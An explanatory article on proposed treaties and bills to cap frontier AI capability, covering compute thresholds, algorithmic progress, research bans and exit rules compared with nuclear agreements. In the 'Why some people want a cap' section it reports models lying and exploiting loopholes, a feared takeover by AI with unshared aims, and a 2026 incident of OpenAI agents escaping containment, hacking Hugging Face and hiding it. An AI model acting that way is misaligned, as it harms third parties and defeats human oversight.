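# Whether international agreements that freeze AI capability lock countries out of future development

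## The proposed agreements and the objection to them

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published several draft treaties that would bar states from building artificial intelligence (AI) above a set limit. They think the most advanced future systems could endanger everybody, including people in countries with no AI industry. A common objection is that such a limit would shut countries, even those that never agreed to it, out of technology they may later want. States have argued over much the same complaint about nuclear technology since the 1960s, so nuclear agreements are the obvious comparison. As of late 2026, no treaty capping AI capability is in force, so the argument is about drafts, national bills and guesses about how governments would apply them.

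### Frontier AI, compute and superintelligence

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write text and software, answer expert questions and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Engineers build such a system from a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training then changes the weights a little at a time until the network scores better on some set of tasks. Training the largest models occupies data centres full of specialised chips.

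"Compute" is shorthand for the calculation used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation by a computer, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP involves a trillion trillion operations. Treaty drafters like compute because they can measure it. As Scholefield, Martin and Barten explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the hardware comes through a concentrated supply chain that governments can watch. The link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern, so some researchers distrust compute as a measure of risk. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a special "systemic risk" category.

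A treaty can set its limit as a capability threshold, which is something an AI system can do, such as copying itself to other computers without help. It can instead use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation treated as a measurable stand-in for capability.

In the treaty drafts, "superintelligence" (SI) means AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone, would roughly match humans across cognitive tasks. The Trump administration now uses "SI" more broadly, for AI of every kind, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses it the same way.

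### Why some people want a cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the fullest cases for a cap. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for many years. They argue that because an automatic process sets a model's weights during training, nobody can tell what goals the finished system has or replace them with better ones. Present models already sometimes lie to their users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that outclassed humans at everything and pursued aims they did not share could take control permanently, leaving humanity no second attempt.

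Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about a kind of system that nobody has observed, so they warrant caution. The MIRI team argues that the exact figure hardly matters, since governments already take strict precautions in the nuclear industry against risks hundreds of times less likely.

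Events in 2026 brought the worry to a wider audience. In July over a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the firm Hugging Face, as Axios recounted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide what they were doing. The episode is good evidence that developers can lose control of current systems. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, where the case still rests on inference. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, contrasted superintelligence with older dangers by noting that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down.

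Supporters' case for a worldwide cap also depends on when it takes effect and which countries it covers. They want the limit set well below the point of danger because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police its use as well as its development, which is harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last until the next-closest country caught up, probably a couple of years later.

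Supporters' reasoning implies that a cap on AI capability fails if its coverage has gaps, so they have a strong motive to extend it to unwilling countries.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote one of the earliest complete texts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Its fourteen articles centre on a "Moratorium Threshold", a compute limit above which no party may develop, possess or use an AI system for civilian or military purposes. Between that limit and a lower one, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use. Parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and would work towards an international agency to enforce the treaty and towards sharing the benefits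 of safe AI. The treaty would take effect after two ratifications, so nearly every state could still be outside it at that point. Miotti drew openly on existing arms-control law, and his article on ending an AI arms race follows the disarmament clause of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty almost phrase for phrase.

By early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues had surveyed proposals of this kind and found compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Some proposals set a single threshold above which regulation begins. Others added a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build AI systems, and a few added a third above which nobody could.

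The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, is milder than most such proposals. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits through an international network and could order a pause if they found the risks unacceptable. Development could otherwise continue, so the treaty sets no fixed ceiling. Its weak point is the testing, because Scholefield and colleagues accept that the evaluation of AI models is an immature science, and they cite the British institute's own statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. It is hard to guess how often the audits would lead to a pause.

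In the same month Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, took a harder line in a long essay, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He called for firm caps on the compute used to train AI and on the compute used to run it, with security features in the chips to back up the law. He would "close the gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and focus instead on controllable tools for medicine, science and education. In October 2025 his institute published *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Future of Life Institute), a short public call for a ban on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people signed.

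The MIRI draft followed in November 2025 and is the most detailed of the proposals. Its purpose is to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and hold the first seats on its executive council, and other states would join over time. Parties would prohibit training runs above a compute limit and monitor medium-sized ones. They would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory onwards, and let large clusters operate only in monitored facilities. They would also restrict research into more powerful or more efficient AI methods, because these would let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Self-driving cars and other narrow applications would stay legal. Parties would use export controls to keep chips from states outside the agreement. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and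 sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposal does not exist, and they sketch a staged version that starts with transparency measures. They are also fairly open about the drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, some risk of authoritarian misuse and the end of the American lead.

In 2026 the emphasis moved from limiting compute to banning superintelligence itself. In June, Miotti, by then head of the campaign group ControlAI, called in Persuasion for an international ban whose member countries would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. When the heads of several AI companies proposed "pacing" development in September, he answered that reaching superintelligence more slowly would lead to the same outcome (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk.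 We must ban it*).

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in the United States, and on 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in the British Parliament that ControlAI had drafted. Each would ban superintelligence at home and commit the government to seeking a ban abroad. Neither is close to becoming law. Axios thought support for the American bill unclear, and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that British bills of this type very rarely pass. In November, after Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to ban it and pause advanced AI, according to *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* in Common Dreams.

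The two bills would ban somewhat different things. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most people call AGI. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines it as a system whose ability to neutralise or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police could seriously damage national security. The first definition may cover more than people expect if they picture superintelligence only as a distant, godlike machine.

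### What would end each limit

The proposals differ most sharply in what they allow later.

| Proposal | Date | What it restricts | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | 2023 | AI above a compute limit; human-level AI and superintelligence | The agency may lift the compute limit on compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | March 2025 | Development above a compute threshold without audits | No standing ban; auditors can order a pause |
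| Aguirre's essay | March 2025 | Compute for training and running AI | A deliberate choice by humanity, once science and governance are ready |
| Future of Life Institute statement | October 2025 | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | November 2025 | Large training runs, some research, unmonitored chips | Conditions still open to debate, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems |
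| Sanders and Casar's bill | September 2026 | Superintelligence; for a time, all advanced AI | Ban: nothing. Pause: a working federal regulator with rules in place |
| ControlAI's bill | September 2026 | Superintelligence and steps towards it | No end date or lifting condition |

("Alignment" in the MIRI row is the field's word for making an AI system's goals match what people want.)

Few of these proposals call for a permanent limit. Aguirre writes of closing gates, but his essay expressly leaves room for humanity to build more powerful and independent systems later if it deliberately decides to. The MIRI team expects a halt of "potentially decades" but still treats it as a postponement. The clear exception is the American bill, which would "permanently ban" superintelligence, according to the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to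 Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. That ban would be a domestic statute that a later Congress could repeal, and the announcement leaves open how long any resulting treaty would last. The British draft does not address whether its limits would be permanent. These terms do not settle the harder question of whether a limit that can formally be lifted would ever end in practice.

### The nuclear bargain

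The closest precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which states concluded in 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear technology, such as power reactors, and all parties, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Letting existing nuclear states keep their weapons while barring newcomers is known as grandfathering. The treaty took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion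 text to the MIRI draft, counts 191 parties and credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states. It also notes that the treaty failed to stop four states from building weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which signed but later left.

### The lock-out objection

The old complaint, applied to AI, is that a freeze unfairly removes future technological options from states, especially those that did not join. This argument has four premises.

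1. The limit is permanent.
2. It reaches states that did not consent to it.
3. It removes valuable options, and not only dangerous ones.
4. Its burden falls unfairly.

The second premise needs some care, because a treaty can affect a country that hasn't joined without placing any legal duty on it. If the members control the supply of AI chips and refuse to sell to that country, it is still legally free to build AI systems but lacks the chips to do so. The companion draft openly denies chips to non-parties.

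Supporters have a reply to the third premise that would defeat the whole objection if it worked. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that no country could possess and wield superintelligence as a weapon, since nobody would control it. A country that gave it up would therefore not lose much of an option. But the reply covers only superintelligence, and the drafters deliberately set their limits lower, which would also rule out less capable systems that may be useful. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a response to Miotti in Persuasion, gives the example of AI that could help design either a deadly virus or a universal vaccine. A ban that stopped the first use might also stop the second. ControlAI's draft makes this trade-off explicit by barring a developer on trial from arguing that the work was meant to bring benefits.

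The fourth premise, fairness, does not follow from the other three. A limit could deprive every state of something valuable and still be fair if all states shared the burden equally, or if those that lost most received something in exchange. It is also unclear who would lose most. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead as one of the drawbacks of their plan, whereas the NPT let the leading powers keep their arsenals.

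None of the four premises implies another. A treaty could be permanent without restricting outsiders, or it could deny them chips for ten years and then expire. The strong form of the objection, that a freeze unfairly and permanently takes worthwhile technology from states that never accepted it, requires all four. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance and treated the premises as statistically independent should give the strong form only about a 24% chance.

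Weaker complaints still hold when a premise is false, and some of them are serious. A thirty-year freeze, though not permanent, could keep a medicine from a generation of patients. A state that signs and later regrets it also has a grievance, but the grievance is that it made a bad bargain. Of the proposals in the table, only the Sanders–Casar ban explicitly meets the first premise, and its effect on other countries would depend on agreements that nobody has yet negotiated.

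## What a fixed AI limit actually fixes

A treaty could freeze the capability of AI systems, the compute that developers use to train them, or what researchers may investigate. People who warn that a treaty would "freeze AI" usually don't distinguish between these, but the three have different effects. Developers who kept to the same compute limit for ten years could still end up with far better AI, because they would learn to get more out of each operation. How much technology a country loses therefore depends on what the treaty freezes as well as how long it lasts.

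The American and British bills limit capability, Miotti's treaty limits capability and compute, and the MIRI draft limits research as well. The MIRI draft also gives enough numbers to work out what would happen to each limit over time.

### Why the MIRI draft counts computation

The draft's central promise limits capability by banning parties from building superintelligence, which the text defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly enforce this ban directly, because only a catastrophe would show conclusively that a system met the definition. Scher and colleagues write that they would still prefer to limit capability directly, but that capability is too hard to predict before training and testing for it afterwards is too late.

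The draft limits compute as a substitute for capability, since a developer can estimate compute before the run begins. Anyone who breaks the compute limits without permission is legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever the resulting model can do.

Using the size of a training run as a proxy for risk was already the usual compromise in 2024. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought an ideal agreement might require international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument that a particular system is safe. They used training-run size instead because they considered the field's understanding of AI safety too undeveloped for safety cases. They said only that size is "sometimes" a proxy for risk, which seems right, because a small run with clever methods can produce a more worrying model than a huge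 run with disappointing results.

### The draft's numbers

The draft contains four numerical limits, which its writers describe as best guesses:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval before starting. Below 10²² no one has to ask.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training, meaning further training of a finished model. This limit also covers models that developers trained before the agreement began.
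- Owners may keep AI chips outside monitored facilities only in clusters no more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limits complement each other. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, a small unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the approval level of 10²² operations in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

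To get a training run approved, the developer hands over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors on site check that the run uses only techniques from an approved list, and both countries' inspectors must agree in writing.

The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is lower than some 2025 models needed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They set the ceiling low partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms.

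### How a fixed number drifts

"Algorithmic progress" refers to improvements, often including better data, that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a figure they take from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three to four times a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

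Suppose the threefold rate holds and the treaty's members never change the compute limit. After one year, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 within that limit. After five years, they would need 3⁵, or 243, times less compute than at the start to train an equally capable model. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, so the same limit would permit much better AI.

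Now suppose the members want to hold capability still. They must cut the ceiling to a third of its value every year. It reaches 10²² FLOP when the total saving is a hundredfold, and the time this takes is

t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

At that point the treaty would forbid training runs that the original text allowed anyone to do without telling anybody.

The chip limit has to fall at the same pace. An allowance of sixteen unmonitored H100s shrinks to about five after a year and to less than one after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues extend this reasoning to the point where ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

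Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reaches the same conclusion about compute limits in general. He expects AI to keep improving even under a limit below the levels developers commonly use, because data and algorithms will still improve.

### How fast the drift really is

The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and mainly covers pre-training, the large first stage of training. Newer estimates are mostly higher, but all are uncertain.

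Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed a simple relationship between a model's capability C and its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With their estimates of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, it falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, the ceiling has to drop to 10²² FLOP after about 2.6 years to hold capability fixed.

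The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Taken separately, the families give central rates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Tracking the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable models, gives about nine times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The equation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, which they lacked the data to test.

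The same work estimates that with compute held constant, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the best models in the real world. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so even with compute frozen, AI would advance by that much in about three and a half years, with an estimated range of two to ten years.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI's technical governance team posted in December 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of about a dozen score levels on a composite index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with record-low compute. The required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. At those rates, the compute needed to match a model trained at the ceiling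 would fall to 10²² FLOP in 1.7 or 1.1 years, respectively.

Individual lines in that analysis fall by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year, so the averages are somewhat suspect. A commenter suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result, but withdrew the claim after the author reran the calculation without them and got 16 and 44. Other objections remain, including that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. Many also now rely more on computation after training, so measures based only on training compute overstate progress. The commenter still agreed that three times a year is too low an estimate for catching up. The author's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

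Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of this evidence, estimates a factor of about ten per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its writer treats the figure as a rough guess that might change from one day to the next.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the ceiling must reach 10²² FLOP | Same, across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 years | no range given |
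| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.6 years | 1.2 years to never |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2 years | 1.2 to 6.6 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16× to 60× | 1.7 to 1.1 years | 0.9 to 6.6 years |

There is a good argument that all of these overstate what would happen under a treaty. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a very small run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. If that trend held up to 10²³ FLOP, the saving would exceed 20,000-fold. A ceiling would stop compute from growing. If most measured progress came from scaling up a few such methods, the apparent gains would have been much smaller without that growth, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent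 Algorithms*.

That would make a fixed ceiling better at freezing capability than the simple calculation suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Even if the extrapolation holds, the same study estimates a yearly gain of 2.23 times at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, after 5.7 years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match what the ceiling allowed at the start. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

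Models larger than the treaty would allow already exist, and developers can use their answers to train smaller models, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. Under a ceiling, developers could probably catch up quickly with the best models from before the treaty, then slow down once they had no better model to learn from. Inspectors could try to prevent this by keeping distillation off the approved list, at least for runs large enough to need approval.

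The exact rate of progress without extra compute matters less to the lock-out objection than the table might suggest. At any rate from 2 to 200 times a year, a government that wants to freeze capability has to lower the ceiling below today's approval level within seven years. A fixed ceiling comes close to freezing capability only if this progress is nearly zero. Some published estimates are as low as 1.1 times a year, and at that rate the ceiling would take 48 years to fall to today's approval level, but it would be strange to plan on a rate that low.

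### Why the draft also restricts research

A treaty that fixed only a compute limit would therefore allow more capable AI over time, even if the limit never changed. This weakens the objection that such a treaty would lock countries out. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs roughly 390 H100s for a month, which is within reach of many governments and universities. Member countries that never had giant data centres would get better AI every year as methods improved and spread. The richest companies could no longer pull ahead by building bigger clusters, so over time the treaty might even help latecomers.

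The MIRI team wants to prevent this improvement because it leads towards superintelligence at lower cost. Their draft combines a research ban with limits that can be lowered. Lowering the limits alone would eventually mean inspecting people's homes, and a research ban alone would be risky because some discoveries would slip through. Officials test models from permitted training runs to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and they can lower the limits if the United States and China don't object. Article VIII tries to prevent the discoveries by banning the research that leads to them.

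It restricts four kinds of work:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI that would greatly raise its capability or cut the compute it needs;
- ways of spreading training across many sites, outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would sort restricted work into a controlled category, which governments monitor, and a prohibited category, which they must prevent. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal if it didn't advance general capability. Parties may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work. Each country would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview those researchers.

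The research ban locks countries out more than a compute ceiling alone would, because under a ceiling a country with few chips can still benefit from better methods, its own or other people's. A country outside the treaty doesn't have to obey Article VIII, but it would lose the foreign papers, teachers and collaborators it might otherwise learn from. Members already refuse to sell that country AI chips, and the ban on chip research also stops them from sharing advances that would help it build its own.

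The effect would also outlast the treaty. Members could lift a compute limit in a day, but they would need years to do the research nobody had done in the meantime, and fewer people would be trained to do it.

Controlling knowledge has some nuclear precedent. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes broad categories of information about nuclear weapons and materials secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private company. That law restricts access to existing knowledge, whereas Article VIII is meant to prevent anyone, including the governments that sign, from acquiring the knowledge at all.

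Whether this would work is uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and report that only hundreds are commonly believed to be critical, so governments could probably watch most of them. They concede that a small group with ordinary computers and an unusual approach would be much harder to find. Data is also a problem. Epoch AI thinks better data explains most of the recent progress, and a company that buys better examples for an old training method may not appear to be doing research. The approved list would cover some of this, since it includes methods of selecting and generating data, but only in runs above 10²² FLOP.

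If secret or borderline research continues despite the ban and makes training more efficient, the members' only remaining defence is to lower the compute limits further, which burdens the countries that obey the rules.

### Gains after training, and new kinds of AI

A country can also get more out of a model without training it further. "Inference" is the computation a model uses when it runs, and recent "reasoning" models use a lot of it to work through a problem before answering. The draft's FLOP limits count only training, so a country could stay within the rules and get better answers from an old model by running it for longer on each problem. Someone might also discover a way of phrasing instructions that makes the model perform much better. The definition of training methods excludes such techniques because they don't change the model's weights.

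The draft closes part of this gap. Its commentary extends the research ban to inference algorithms, and inspectors would monitor what large clusters are doing, but mostly to check that nobody is training a model. One proposed safeguard is to connect chips with cables that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to make training practical.

Scher and colleagues defended this light treatment of inference by saying that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Models have improved considerably since then, so governments negotiating now would have to reassess this. If they concluded that running a model had become dangerous, they would need to limit inference too, a possibility Scher and Thiergart raised in 2024. Countries that had expected to keep using existing models would then lose some of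 the freedom to run them that the original treaty allowed.

Sudden discoveries are harder still to plan for. According to work cited by Scher and colleagues, the transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability by 7.2 times, equivalent to nearly two years of gradual improvement at the threefold rate. A different approach to AI, perhaps one modelled more closely on the brain, might need so little compute that the training limits would hardly matter. The draft therefore lets officials extend the research restrictions to any approach that seems likely to lead to superintelligence. As a result, a government that joins can't tell from the text which fields of research its scientists may have to abandon later.

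### Why nuclear limits hold still

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as their precedent for a numerical ceiling. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground at more than 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy released by about a thousand tons of TNT, so no advance in weapon design can change the size of a 150-kiloton explosion.

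The treaty fixed the size of the permitted explosion, which is close to what people feared, but it didn't freeze nuclear weapons technology. Designers could keep testing and refining warheads below the limit, and Scher and colleagues say only that the treaty "at least somewhat" hindered the development of larger ones. A compute ceiling, by contrast, limits an ingredient of AI, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with the same amount of compute.

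The closer nuclear counterpart to compute is fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. Like compute, it is an ingredient, and a skilled designer can manage with somewhat less of it. But physics sets a minimum, so inspectors who account for the material by weight don't have to worry that a bomb will need a third as much next year and a ninth as much the year after. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for training AI. Scher and colleagues point out that humans learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

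Comparing an AI freeze to nuclear controls makes the freeze look less restrictive than it would be. Inspectors can guard nuclear material for decades without having to keep lowering the amount they treat as dangerous, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can let its members pursue peaceful nuclear technology. A treaty that froze AI capability for decades would probably have to restrict ever smaller computers and more kinds of research, so a country would give up more in the treaty's twentieth year than in its first.

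## Whether a freeze would be permanent

How much a country would lose under a freeze depends on how long the treaty stays in force. A limit could be permanent in three senses. It is legally permanent if the treaty has no end date and its members have no right to leave. It is procedurally permanent if the treaty allows members to end it but a single government can block them. It is politically permanent if governments have the power to lift it but none dares to. The first premise of the lock-out objection is true if the limit is permanent in any one of these senses.

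### When a treaty has no exit clause

Treaties are rarely permanent in law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the general rules for leaving them (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 54, a state may leave in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Any treaty can therefore be ended if all its members agree.

Article 56 covers treaties with no terms about ending or leaving them. Finke gives the United Nations Charter as an example of a treaty without termination conditions. Members of such a treaty may not leave unless they originally meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and even then they must give at least twelve months' notice. A treaty that omits these terms is therefore harder to leave than one that has "unlimited duration" but includes a withdrawal clause.

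The last resort is Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances. A state can use it only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Finke thinks the most likely case for an AI treaty is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. This argument would probably fail, because the MIRI draft has several provisions about outsiders and its members could hardly claim they had not foreseen the possibility. A state that wanted to leave because AI had turned out to be safe would have the same problem, since the reason for postponing development is that this might happen.

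A state also can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty. For example, a government couldn't secretly train a forbidden model, find it harmless and leave for that reason. Even a state with a good case has to notify the others of its reasons and normally wait at least three months. If another party objects, the two sides must first look for a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after a year, either side can start formal conciliation.

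A country has a better way out if another member cheats. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a serious breach by one member radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. An AI cap seems to be that sort of treaty, because one secret project could endanger everyone or put a rival far ahead.

### How other treaties have ended

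Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental regimes and found that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their drafters mostly planned for a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

| Treaty | Intended duration | States that have used the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | None; later treaties replaced it |
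| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a party gave notice | Japan |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years at first | North Korea, though others dispute it |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | No end date | United States, twice |
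| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | None |

A treaty of unlimited duration can still end. The ABM Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building certain missile defences, lasted thirty years. President George W. Bush then gave notice and withdrew, complaining that it stopped his government from developing protection against terrorists and rogue states. His complaint was close to the worry that a freeze would lock countries out of future development. Scher and colleagues give another example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

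The fact that nobody has left some treaties is weaker evidence than it seems that a freeze would last. No nuclear-armed state ever joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so its members had little to regain by leaving. Nobody has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin, as Russian president, admitted that his country had violated it. A state willing to cheat can recover a forbidden option without withdrawing, so only the members that comply remain locked out.

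### The NPT's first 25 years

The NPT gives some support to the worry that a temporary cap would become permanent. Its initial term was 25 years, after which the parties had to decide by majority whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they chose to continue it indefinitely, so the restriction that countries had accepted for 25 years became open-ended.

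An end date therefore guarantees only that states will have to make a decision when it arrives. It is hard to know how much more the 1995 decision shows, since the parties had lived with the treaty for a generation and many may simply have thought it worth keeping. Fixed-term treaties do sometimes expire. New START, the 2010 successor to the START treaty, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia extended it, and it has now expired.

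The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Only North Korea has tried to use this clause. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many other parties don't recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still counts North Korea as violating the treaty.

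After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on it, but they didn't stop the weapons programme. Scher and colleagues treat the sanctions as precedent for acting against a country that has already left a treaty. So even with an exit clause, other countries may never accept that a departing state is free to use the technology, and may still fail to keep the technology from it.

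### Seven ways to end a cap

Since older treaties offer no model for ending a cap on purpose, Finke tries to design one. He assumes a compute limit signed by China and the NATO countries, with some weaker AI developers still outside. The members would raise the limit in steps, and he calls whatever triggers a step a relaxation condition. He grades seven types on four qualities:

- accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to game it;
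- verifiability, or how easily everyone can agree that the condition holds;
- sovereignty, the freedom it leaves each government to change its mind;
- precedent in earlier treaties.

| What would end or relax the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
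| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions for members to specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and they aren't entirely consistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as medium in his table but low in his text.

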